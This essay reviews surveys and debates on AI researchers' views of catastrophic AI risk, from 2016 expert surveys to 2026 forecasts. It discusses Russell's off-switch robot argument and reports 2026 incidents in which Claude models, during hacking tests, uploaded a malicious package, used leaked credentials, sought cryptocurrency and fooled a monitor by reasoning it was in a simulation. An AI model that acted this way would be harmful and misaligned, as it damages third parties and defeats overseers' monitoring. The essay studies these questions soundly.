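The survey by Grace and colleagues was the first in the AI Impacts series. In May and June 2016 they wrote to everyone who had published the year before at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two of the leading machine learning conferences. Of the 1,634 authors, 352 (21%) answered. The invitation did not mention the survey's topic, so people's views on AI risk should have had less effect on whether they took part.

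Respondents answered a modified version of Müller and Bostrom's question about long-run outcomes, in which machines had to beat human workers at every task and the worst outcome was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median answer for that outcome was 5%. The average was about 9%, because a few people gave very large numbers. Müller and Bostrom published only averages for this question, so the 9% is the comparable figure. It is close to the 6% and 8% from their two mainstream groups, even though different teams ran the two surveys and used different lists of practitioners.

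AI Impacts' *Media discussion of 2016 ESPAI* notes that press reports usually described a 5% chance of an outcome near extinction as low. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), Katja Grace argued instead that it is "worthy of special note" whenever scientists give a project they know well such a chance, though she allowed that people might be misusing small probabilities. Her view is more convincing, because whether 5% is low depends on the outcome, and nobody would license a nuclear reactor with a 5% chance of killing everyone. Still, people who give such a number may not worry much in daily life, and other answers in the survey suggest that many respondents didn't.

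The survey showed respondents a short version of Russell's argument, which combines instrumental convergence with the difficulty of specifying human values. About 70% said the argument pointed to a problem that was at least moderately important. Yet 63% said working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field, and only 8% said it was more valuable.

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed a similar group in 2019 for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They contacted 2,652 authors from the 2018 editions of the same two conferences, along with the people who had answered in 2016. The 373 who answered the question about outcomes gave "extremely bad" a lower median probability, 2%. Most of them had received a less demanding definition of the machines in question, which only had to outperform the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. The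 new definition may not explain the lower figure, because respondents given the old one did not have a significantly different outlook overall.

The drop may not mean much. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so a median can jump from 2% to 5% when a few people in the middle change their answers. It is safer to say that the median machine learning author of the late 2010s gave a chance between 2% and 5%.

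### The summer before ChatGPT

AI Impacts repeated its survey between June 12 and August 3, 2022, about four months before ChatGPT appeared. It contacted about 4,271 people who had published at the same two conferences in 2021 and received 738 responses, some of them partial (*2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). Most of the questions were the same as in 2016.

| | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
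| Median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome | 5% | 5% |
| Average chance of an "extremely bad" outcome | 9% | 14% |
| Respondents who put that chance at 50% or more | 3% | 9% |
| Called Russell's problem at least moderately important | 70% | 82% |
| Thought it less valuable to work on now than other problems | 63% | 40% |
| Wanted society to give safety research higher priority | 49% | 69% |

The unchanged median hides wide disagreement. In 2022, 25% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome no chance, while 48% gave it at least a 10% chance. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) highlights the growth of the most worried group, and that growth is the main reason to think concern was rising before ChatGPT.

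Concern rose between 2016 and 2022, but not because researchers had come to expect powerful machines sooner. Their combined forecast for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved only from 2061 to 2060, as Grace and colleagues report in their later paper on the series. The increase also doesn't show that individual researchers changed their minds, because newcomers may have arrived more worried. Machine learning had grown so fast that the 2021 conferences had at least five times as many reachable authors as the 2015 conferences, so at least four-fifths of the people eligible for the 2022 survey had not been eligible in 2016.

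Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, explains that she added two questions to find out what people meant by the vague phrase "extremely bad". One group of 149 respondents gave a median chance of 5% that AI advances would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Another group of 162 gave a median chance of 10% that the same outcome would result from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", a scenario close to AI takeover.

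These two medians can't both be right, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Grace suspects the discrepancy is due to chance, since different people answered each question and many of them chose either 5% or 10%. AI Impacts also suggests that the more specific story may have felt more probable. Whatever the reason, these researchers did not find loss of control far-fetched when it was described in plain words.

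Many of the same researchers had a low opinion of other people's fears. Grace and colleagues found that in 2022, 59% of the researchers they asked said concerns about future risks from AI were due "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research. So a practitioner could think that most public worry was confused and still put the chance of disaster at 5% or more. This may help explain why practitioners sounded so dismissive in the press. A reporter who asked a researcher about a film or Elon Musk's latest remark would hear about the misunderstandings, but probably not about the researcher's own estimate of the risk.

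The published results for 2016 and 2022 do not show whether respondents who had thought more about the subject were more worried about the risks. In 2016, 39% said they had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, and 33% said "a little" or "very little". Grace and colleagues did compare risk answers in this way for 2023. The median probability given for extinction or similar disempowerment was 9% among those who had thought more and 5% among those who had thought less, though people may think more about a danger because it already worries them.

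### Language researchers and nuclear war

Researchers in natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with human language, were about as close to the technology behind ChatGPT as anyone outside the companies building it. In 2022 Julian Michael, Ari Holtzman and colleagues asked them whether it was plausible that decisions made by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Grace and colleagues report that 36% agreed and 64% disagreed.

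Both sides can cite this result, because more than a third of respondents accepted that their kind of work could plausibly lead to something as bad as nuclear war, and nearly two-thirds did not. The question's wording makes it hard to conclude more. Someone who put the chance at 3% might or might not call that plausible. Someone who expected the catastrophe in 2130 would have to disagree, while someone who feared that a faulty automated system might launch missiles could agree without believing in AI takeover. Only 327 of the 6,323 researchers in the target population answered, about 5%, so respondents may have been unusually interested in such questions.

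### The persuasion tournament

The evidence so far mostly fits a field that was divided and moderately worried. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament seems to reverse the pattern. Ezra Karger and colleagues brought together superforecasters, who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests, and specialists in several dangers. From June to October, participants estimated the chances of various disasters, first alone and then in teams, with incentives to persuade one another.

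Grace and colleagues give median estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI specialists, so on this measure the people closer to AI were more worried. The specialists' estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 0.5% to 10%, but that interval only just overlaps with the superforecasters'. Months of argument did little to bring the two groups' views closer.

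How the organizers recruited their specialists matters a great deal here. Karger and colleagues describe contacting organizations that work on existential risk, university departments and company laboratories, and advertising on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people expressed interest, and the organizers offered places to those whose backgrounds showed the most expertise. They ended up with 80 experts, including 32 who specialized in AI. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many people in it regard AI as one of the greatest dangers.

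These specialists included well-published AI researchers, but they had volunteered to spend months thinking about extinction, and many already belonged to circles that took the risk seriously. The tournament therefore shows that experts in AI can be considerably more worried than good forecasters, but not what a typical machine learning researcher would have said.

The tournament's 3% also can't be compared directly with the 5% from AI Impacts. The tournament asked about extinction by 2100, whether or not high-level machine intelligence arrives by then. AI Impacts' main question set no deadline, assumed that the machines would arrive, and also counted outcomes as bad as extinction. Someone who gave 5% there and saw a 60% chance of arrival by 2100 would give 3% in the tournament if they thought that no other kind of AI could cause extinction and that any disaster would follow quickly. The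 way people enter their answers matters even more. Karger and colleagues found that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI fell by a factor of nearly a million when they were first shown examples of very unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to working with numbers and their estimates may be steadier, but this result is a good reason not to draw strong conclusions from the difference between 3% and 5%.

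### Whether outside scientists were more worried

The claim that practitioners were more skeptical than outside scientists compares two populations, but these surveys properly sampled only the practitioners. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents for their home discipline and counted 107 computer scientists, 20 philosophers and 10 mathematicians or physicists, but they did not report how the disciplines differed on risk. Such a breakdown would have been weak evidence about philosophers and physicists in general, because most respondents had come to the survey through AI conferences or AI research.

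The tournament came closer, because its specialists in nuclear and biological risks answered the same question about AI. Their median answer was 2%, compared with 3% among the AI specialists. The two intervals overlap almost completely, so this is no evidence that experts from other fields were more worried. But the organizers had chosen these specialists, like the AI specialists, for their knowledge of a catastrophic risk, so they were not typical of scientists in fields such as biology.

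None of these surveys collected answers to the same question about AI risk from a sample of ordinary physicists, mathematicians or philosophers. The belief that scientists outside the field were more alarmed therefore rests on public figures such as Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Martin Rees. The median physicist in 2016 might also have said 5%, or might have said 0%.

The surveys give firmer evidence about practitioners, who as a group were moderately worried but disagreed widely with one another. Before 2022, most were mildly skeptical, in that they did not think AI risk deserved priority over their other work. Only a minority thought there was no problem at all, so the famous skeptics were not representative of the field.

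They may have been a poor guide even to the field's most eminent members. The researchers who answered the 2016 survey had fewer citations on average than those who did not, about 2,700 against 4,500, and fewer years in the field, which might explain the worry that surveys found. But among the 100 most-cited authors, the 29 who answered Müller and Bostrom gave catastrophe an average chance of 8%, almost the same as the 9% from ordinary machine learning authors in 2016. With so few answers this is only suggestive, since the other 71 may have thought the whole question silly.

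## The view that practitioners knew the technology better

Skeptical practitioners usually explained the disagreement by saying that they knew how AI systems worked and most of the people issuing warnings did not. The full argument has four parts. People who build AI systems see how narrow the systems are and how easily they fail. People who see only demonstrations assume that a machine with one impressive skill has all the abilities of a person with that skill. Software has no drives unless someone builds them in, so it will not seek power on its own. Engineers make a technology safe as they develop it, as they did with cars and aircraft. If all four claims are true, the practitioners' skepticism reflected good judgment.

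### What the builders could see

The roboticist Rodney Brooks set out much of this case in an essay on seven mistakes in AI prediction (Brooks 2017), one of which was confusing performance with competence. If a stranger tells us that a photo shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we assume the stranger also knows roughly how far a Frisbee flies and that people can't eat one. The image-labeling systems of 2017 could produce the same caption, but they could only label images. Brooks thought that people who heard about the captions assumed the systems had this other knowledge too.

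Words borrowed from human life made this mistake easier. "Learning" suggests an ability to pick up new subjects quickly, but a machine learning system of that time needed engineers to prepare its data and design its structure for each new problem. Brooks wrote that AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, could not cope with a small change to the rules, as a good human player can, and that a team of more than 100 scientists had supported it. Those scientists knew how much work the victory had taken, which most newspaper readers did not see.

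In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a tool that the software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly repeating a doctor's diagnosis. Someone who has looked for errors like this has good reason to distrust a high test score.

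Practitioners did know things about existing systems that the public didn't, but it is less clear that the best-known warnings depended on the mistake Brooks described. Nick Bostrom was writing about machines that did not exist yet, and he did not infer their abilities from image captions. Stuart Russell knew the limits of image-captioning programs as well as Brooks did. Brooks's criticism fits the press better. He attacked a 2017 news story implying that robots would replace 95% of American grounds and maintenance workers within 20 years. No robots were doing that work at the time.

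### From present systems to later ones

Knowing what a system can't do today is different from knowing what its successors won't do in ten years. Brooks inferred the second from the first when he discussed programs that might improve their own code. He wrote in 2017 that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student could after one month of a first programming class, and he concluded that AI was a long way from being better than people at writing AI. His description of existing programs was fair, but by November 2026 an AI could train a small language model from scratch after a single request, as Vincent Conitzer found when he tried it.

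Brooks also warned against assuming that rapid progress will continue. Between 2003 and 2007, the storage on a $400 iPod doubled every year, from 10 to 160 gigabytes. At that rate, the 2017 model would have held about 160,000 gigabytes, but the largest held 128. Storage stopped growing once people could carry their whole music collection. He called the success of deep learning an isolated event that took thirty years and that nobody had predicted. He said no law determines how often such events happen.

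This is an equally good reason to doubt confident predictions of fast or slow progress. If nobody foresaw the last breakthrough, people who know today's methods well can't rule out another one soon. Brooks partly admitted this. He cited the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's rule that an elderly, distinguished scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong, and wrote that he should probably be wary of it himself.

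Conitzer thinks that AI researchers have had to correct their expectations twice, in opposite directions. Before deep learning, they kept finding that methods worked less well than they had hoped, especially on large, messy real-world problems. More recently, some methods have worked much better than they expected. He now finds it very hard to name a concrete task that AI researchers would confidently say AI won't be able to do for a long time. Practitioners had gained real knowledge from years of failed experiments, but some of that knowledge went out of date.

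The writer Benjamin Todd has collected evidence on whether people who know the technology make better forecasts. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what those leaders predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months. His own forecasts for the first two tests below were bolder than most people's.

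| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, in human working hours | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
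| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher, asked in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

This ranking partly supports the skeptics' premise, since people who knew the technology forecast its abilities better than people who were merely good at forecasting. But it counts against using that premise to dismiss talk of powerful AI, because the people with the best access to the technology expected the fastest progress. Ordinary expertise also had limits. More than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences answered the mathematics question, and their median forecast was off by about 28 years for an event less than two years away.

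Todd's scorecard has weaknesses. Todd is one of the people it scores, and he had already argued in public that AI might match human abilities by 2030. It covers 18 months of fast progress, which favors anyone who habitually predicts fast progress. The same exercise in the 1960s would have given a poor score to Herbert Simon, who expected a computer to be world chess champion by 1967, thirty years too early. Company leaders also have a commercial reason to make bold forecasts, so their success may be partly luck. Todd didn't score physicists or philosophers as separate groups, so his results can't show whether practitioners forecast better than the outside scientists who warned about AI risk.

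Skeptics did better on how quickly AI would change the economy. Most forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. Brooks had stressed that businesses replace equipment slowly. Even new factories in 2017 used controllers of a type introduced in 1968, and he had seen factory computers running software from 1990. An engineer who has installed machines in factories has direct experience of such delays. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks's more recent prediction that we were "not on the verge of the elimination of coding as a job".

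None of this settles who understands the danger. Two people could have predicted the FrontierMath score exactly and still disagreed about whether such a system would resist being switched off. Practitioners can improve their judgment about experiments by predicting hundreds of results, since they usually learn each result within weeks. Nobody has had such practice at judging whether machines more capable than people would stay under human control. Knowing how training shapes a model's behavior surely helps with that judgment, but nobody has measured how much.

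### Drives that nobody built in

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that intelligence is a means of achieving goals and does not supply the goals. This argument does not depend on AI progress being slow. Animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favored those that had it, and AI systems have not been through natural selection. LeCun and Zador also noted that orangutans are highly intelligent but mostly solitary, and that dominance in animals seems to depend more on testosterone than on intelligence. They compared intelligence to horns, which help an animal survive but do not give it a drive to dominate.

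Skeptical practitioners were right that intelligence and ambition are different things, but Bostrom's warning about indifferent machines starts from the same distinction. Brooks dismissed the story of a machine that converts the universe into paper clips because he thought a program clever enough to subvert human society would understand the problems it was causing. It probably would, but it could understand what people want without having the same goals.

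Software can also contain things that people didn't put into it. Fortune (2026), in an excerpt from Robert Wright's book *The God Test*, quotes Geoffrey Hinton on language systems in 2018. Hinton said they had plenty of linguistic knowledge, "but it wasn't put in by people". The systems had acquired it by learning to predict the next word. This doesn't refute LeCun, because knowledge is not a drive, but it means that a list of what engineers designed would not cover everything in a trained system.

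Russell challenged LeCun and Zador in an online exchange, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch it off first, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 point and there is a 10% chance that the person will intervene. Leaving the person alone earns 0.9 points on average, while pressing the button earns 1. Pressing the button is therefore the best plan, as it would be for any chance of interference above zero, and the robot needs no survival instinct, hatred or wish for power to choose it.

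Zador replied that attacking people is risky because they retaliate. If retaliation has a 30% chance of stopping the robot, pressing the button earns only 0.7 points on average, and the robot does better by leaving the person alone. This argument depends on people being able to retaliate effectively, so it is less reassuring about a machine that can outmaneuver them.

LeCun relied mainly on safeguards. If engineers subtract 5 points for harming a person, the button becomes a terrible choice. He compared Russell's robot to a car without brakes and asked why anyone would be stupid enough to build one. But the penalty covers only the harms that someone thought to include. If locking the door carries no penalty, the robot can keep the person away from the switch and still earn its full point. Zador had suggested that a very powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch instead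 of killing anyone. Russell answered that a machine nobody could switch off was one of the things he wanted to avoid.

LeCun didn't deny that a goal could give a machine a reason to protect itself, but he thought the reason would be weak and easy to remove. A robot sent to fetch coffee would lose that reason once it delivered the coffee, engineers could change a machine's objectives when problems appeared, and a second machine built only to stop the first would win. Russell replied that Facebook, LeCun's employer, had already given a powerful system the wrong objective when it chose what to show people by maximizing clicks. LeCun pointed out that the company had since changed this. Facebook is good evidence that competent engineers choose bad objectives and can correct them, but its software didn't resist the correction.

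Yoshua Bengio, who moderated much of the exchange, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, but that Russell was not. If he was right, part of the dispute was about how much risk is acceptable, and a neural network pioneer has no special authority on that.

### Safety as ordinary engineering

LeCun expected AI to become safe the way jetliners did after early models lost their wings. Narayanan and Kapoor have developed this idea into the most complete current version of the skeptical case. They regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They expect its abilities to keep growing, and in a later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they even warned that readers who had moved toward their view because GPT-5 disappointed them might have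 misunderstood it.

They expect safety to come largely from the way organizations adopt technology. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through similar practice and correction, but this took more than twenty years because mistakes on the road can kill people. Companies give a system more responsibility only after the system has done less important jobs reliably. An overly literal robot told to fetch paper clips as quickly as possible might steal them, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it make major decisions. Engineers can also limit each system's access to what its job requires, monitor its behavior and make its actions reversible.

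Narayanan and Kapoor support this with the record of four self-driving car companies. Of these, Waymo was cautious and did well, while Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit had worse safety records and failed. As a counterexample, they give social media companies, which faced much weaker pressure to be safe because it was hard to prove what harm their algorithms had done. A car crash is easy to see and to blame on someone. Bostrom objected to relying on tests because a machine that behaves well until it has enough power to stop doing so would give its owners no such warning.

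Narayanan and Kapoor answer that deception is "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to look for signs of deception. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this, arguing that control is not enough if the systems do not share human aims. It also objects to calling some risks "speculative" and giving them lower priority. Narayanan and Kapoor use that word for risks that further research may show to be zero, such as an asteroid that in early 2025 seemed to have a 2% chance of hitting the earth. But astronomers kept watching that asteroid until they knew whether it would hit. The comparison therefore supports research on takeover, which Narayanan and Kapoor also favor, better than it supports setting the subject aside.

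They acknowledge that their forecast leaves out military AI and doesn't try to predict what will follow the advanced but controllable systems they describe. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they add that attackers don't have to wait for organizations that are slow to adopt AI, and that they do not expect a smooth transition by default. They were discussing people who misuse AI, but an AI system acting against its owners' wishes might not have to wait either.

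### The break-ins of 2026

Some recent failures offer a small test of whether AI systems behave like tools. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examined four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. Each test asked a model to retrieve a secret from a target machine. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a setup error had left it connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

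Someone who sees AI as a tool can point out that people told the models to attack something, connected them to the internet by mistake, and ran them without the safeguards used on released models. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no attempts to hide evidence and no coordination with other AI agents. In a simulated version of the worst case, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, versus roughly 30% for two newer models. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this kind of improvement once engineers have found a fault.

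Other findings fit that view less well. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. When researchers reran parts of the episode with stronger signs that the systems were real, its actions barely changed until the evidence was unmistakable. One of the automated monitors that Anthropic tested afterward would have missed the attack because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Mythos 5 had also searched for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which it needed to get an email address and upload the package. Nobody had built in a desire for money. This supports Russell's claim that a task can be enough to make a machine seek resources, although the model sought them only for the task, as LeCun would have predicted.

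Working closely with the models helped Anthropic's staff more in investigating the incidents than in predicting them. They had trained the models and could study the models' written reasoning and internal activity, but their checks before release had not led them to expect misbehavior this serious. In July they described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September they had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward continuing the task, and they could not find a single root cause. Conitzer, looking at leading AI models more broadly, is not sure researchers clearly anticipated several of the new safety failures of the past two years.

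## The view that practitioners had not examined the arguments

The knowledge explanation assumes that practitioners had weighed the warnings and found them weak. In *Diary of a Doomer*, David Krueger, who later helped interview researchers about automating AI research, recalls considering three possibilities when he began a master's degree at the University of Montreal in 2013. The experts might have good reasons not to worry about human extinction, they might be looking forward to AI replacing humanity, or they might not have thought about it. He found that a few researchers did welcome replacement, but he concluded that most had not really thought about the issue.

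Montreal was then among the best places to study deep learning. Krueger remembers a labmate there asking over drinks what would happen after AI became superhuman. Krueger said it would probably "eat the earth", and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy. They seemed surprised that he had a view at all. After Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared, Yoshua Bengio, one of Krueger's supervisors, played down the danger on Canadian radio and said people read too much science fiction. Krueger objected on the group's mailing list, and the discussion ran to 66 replies, 11 of them from Bengio. In person, Bengio argued that whales have bigger brains than people but aren't superintelligent.

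The whale argument is a poor reply to Bostrom, who did not claim that bigger brains are always smarter. But it is the argument Krueger remembers most vividly after more than a decade, and the 66 emails probably contained better ones. Krueger also has a side in this dispute, because he initiated a public statement on extinction risk. His story is good evidence that a leading laboratory had no ready answer in 2013, but weaker evidence of how its members answered once someone pressed them.

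In *Facing AI extinction*, a 2023 New Scientist article, Krueger gave mainly "cultural and historical" reasons why researchers dismissed AI risk. He wrote that after several waves of hype, most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence. When people outside the field asked, researchers called them ignorant, although in his experience the researchers often didn't know the arguments themselves.

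### What the AI winters taught

Conitzer (2016), in *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence*, gives a history of the culture Krueger describes that is more sympathetic to the researchers. In the 1950s, computers began to do things that few people had expected, and researchers promised far more. Then methods that had worked on small examples failed on real problems, which were larger and messier. For example, if a program plans by checking every possible sequence of actions and has ten actions to choose from at each step, it must check 1,000 sequences for a three-step plan but 100 billion billion for a 20-step plan. AI's reputation and funding declined, an episode known as an AI winter, and the cycle later repeated.

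Out of caution, many people in machine learning stopped calling themselves AI researchers, and others chose narrow problems such as scheduling the Hubble Space Telescope's observations. Researchers won respect by finding better algorithms for established problems. Conitzer's introductory course, which he considered typical, briefly covered whether a computer can really understand anything and then moved on to writing programs to play games like Connect Four. A student could easily earn a doctorate in AI without anyone asking whether a superhuman machine would let people switch it off.

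Conitzer saw how researchers reacted to that kind of question when Bostrom spoke at an AI conference in Phoenix in 2016. Some people complained on social media that the invitation gave Bostrom credibility he did not deserve. Oren Etzioni drew supportive laughs by pointing out that the talk had no data, though he acknowledged that this was unavoidable given the subject. Tom Dietterich, the president of AAAI, doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen and asked what experiments could test the idea.

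Dietterich's question was fair, and researchers can test parts of the argument on weaker systems. But Krueger points out that no safe experiment can settle whether a system will kill everyone. A field that ignores whatever it can't test will ignore this question whether or not the danger is real.

Conitzer also described reasons for doubt other than neglect of the arguments, and these are a version of the knowledge explanation. Researchers had seen computers beat chess champions with special-purpose methods that solved few other problems, so they had come to expect each new success to leave the hard problems untouched.

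The AI winters can't be the whole explanation, because Arthur Samuel dismissed Norbert Wiener's warning in 1960, during the field's first period of optimism. A preference for hard evidence doesn't distinguish AI from physics either, and several of the best-known people worried about AI risk came from physics. The winters better explain why AI researchers in the 1990s and 2000s avoided talking about superhuman machines, even though their predecessors had readily made predictions about them.

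By November 2026, AI could already do so much that the subject required much less speculation. Conitzer finds that academics are still a bit more cautious than others about the future. Some researchers now tell him that AI will surely surpass people at every cognitive task soon enough, yet they seem to live as they did before. So a researcher can expect powerful AI and still not dwell on where it leads.

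### Engineering and philosophy

A practitioner might also have heard the argument for concern and decided that arguments of that kind prove very little. The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt describes two approaches to AI risk in *More Is Different for AI* (2022). In the definitions Field quotes, the engineering approach is to start from existing systems and look for problems that are already serious, or small ones that will probably get worse. The philosophy approach is to start from the most advanced systems anyone can imagine and use thought experiments that would be implausible with today's technology.

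In 2015, an engineer could have examined every image classifier at their workplace and found no sign that any would resist being switched off, because a classifier has no information about the switch. The engineer would sensibly have worked on a fault the classifiers did have. A philosopher considering the same question would have imagined a machine that has a goal and understands its own situation, and asked what that machine would do. Both could have been careful and well informed and still disagreed about what deserved attention.

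According to Steinhardt, committed engineers tend to regard the philosophical approach as confused and ungrounded, while committed philosophers think most engineering work has little to do with long-term safety. He put the median machine learning researcher's sympathy for the philosophical approach at about 0%. That figure was his impression and probably too low, since most researchers surveyed in 2016 took Stuart Russell's argument seriously. Steinhardt started out mostly on the engineering side but came to think that machine learning researchers underrate philosophy and philosophers underrate data. He also expected future systems to differ in kind from present ones.

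Presentation may have mattered too. In a pilot study, Vael Gates and Collin Burns showed introductory readings on AI safety to 28 machine learning researchers, who preferred the more technical and less philosophical ones. Other machine learning researchers had written most of the ones they preferred.

### Gates's interviews

Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, had also asked researchers directly what they thought of the arguments. In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Of these, 92 came from lists of people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. The invitation did not mention AI safety. But few people replied, and Gates acknowledged that this biased the sample toward friendly people.

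*Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* (Shermohammed and Gates, 2023) reports that 76% of the interviewees had heard of AI safety in some form, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. Some interviewees also had unsettled opinions about the future. Thirty said at some point that AI with roughly human-level general abilities would never exist, but nine of them also estimated when it might arrive. These results support Krueger's impression that many researchers had not thought much about the subject.

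Gates asked interviewees about the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates also asked about the argument that such systems will have an incentive to prevent people from switching them off. Interviewees were fairly evenly divided on both. Those who disagreed said that normal development would solve these problems, that testing would catch them, that nobody would give a system such a bad objective, or that humans are not perfectly aligned with one another either. Yann LeCun raised similar objections against Russell in 2019, after years of public debate. If newcomers to the subject raise the same objections as people who know it well, teaching them the literature may not change their minds.

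The answers also suggest that familiarity with AI alignment made only a modest difference. Of the 55 researchers who called the first argument valid at some point in the interview, 30 had never heard of AI alignment. A little over half of those new to the term accepted the argument, compared with roughly 60% of those who knew it. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2023) describes prior familiarity as "weakly but fairly robustly" linked to sympathy for the arguments.

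Gates also found that researchers who rejected the arguments had lower h-indices on average, which fits poorly with the knowledge explanation. A researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each. Sympathetic researchers also tended to work at higher-ranked universities. Gates compared many pairs of variables without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some of these links may be due to chance, but they don't support the idea that the most accomplished researchers had recognized flaws in the arguments.

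Five to six months later, Gates wrote to 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. About half said that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. An hour's conversation seems unlikely to have affected so many people if they had already examined the subject thoroughly. However, Gates did not ask which way their beliefs had moved, and had no comparison group of people interviewed about something else.

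Many researchers also assumed that companies, governments or society in general would keep things from getting out of control. Relying on others in this way is common and not unreasonable, but if most researchers in a field do it, their lack of concern is poor evidence that anyone has examined the arguments.

### What researchers thought the public had misunderstood

Practitioners had their own theory about who was ignorant. The 2016 AI Impacts survey asked some respondents how far people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research, and what the most important misunderstandings were. Of the 118 who answered the first question, 74 also described a misunderstanding. AI Impacts sorted their comments into categories, sometimes putting one comment in several. These were the most common:

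| Misunderstanding | Respondents (of 74) |
|---|---|
| Underestimating how far off general AI is at the present rate | 13 |
| Thinking AI will control us or be in conflict with us | 11 |
| Overestimating what current AI can do | 10 |
| Underestimating the distance to general, open-ended abilities | 9 |
| Expecting humans to become obsolete | 7 |
| Taking ideas from fiction | 7 |
| Expecting AI to be human-like or sentient | 6 |

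Most of these comments are about how advanced AI was or how soon it would improve. Relatively few are about whether a very capable machine would be dangerous. The 11 people who dismissed conflict with AI were at least disputing that conclusion, as were five others who said the public wrongly expected AI to go outside its programming. This doesn't show that the rest had no answer to instrumental convergence, because they were explaining what ordinary people got wrong, and the question covered everyone from Russell to readers of stories about killer robots.

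Grace (2017), who helped run the survey and was worried about AI risk herself, read the researchers' comments to see whether they were right about her. She thought they were probably right about the state of the technology, and she tentatively came to expect general AI later than she had before. But she suspected that they had misunderstood the disagreement. AI researchers often assume that nobody should worry about something decades before it is likely to happen, so they think anyone who is worried must expect dangerous AI soon, and they correct a forecast that the person may never have made.

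### Field's survey

Severin Field set out to measure familiarity with the arguments directly. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, and 111 responded. He used the language model Claude to extract a list of objections to AI safety from 42 transcripts of interviews that Gates had conducted. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5. Five of the statements form the two clusters of belief that Field identified.

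| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers' mean | Academics' mean | Industry mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
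| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

People who agreed with one of the top three statements tended to agree with the other two. Field calls this view "AI as a controllable tool" and the opposite view, which covers the bottom two statements, "AI as an uncontrollable agent." The two views overlap among respondents. Since 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought such risks were overstated, at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

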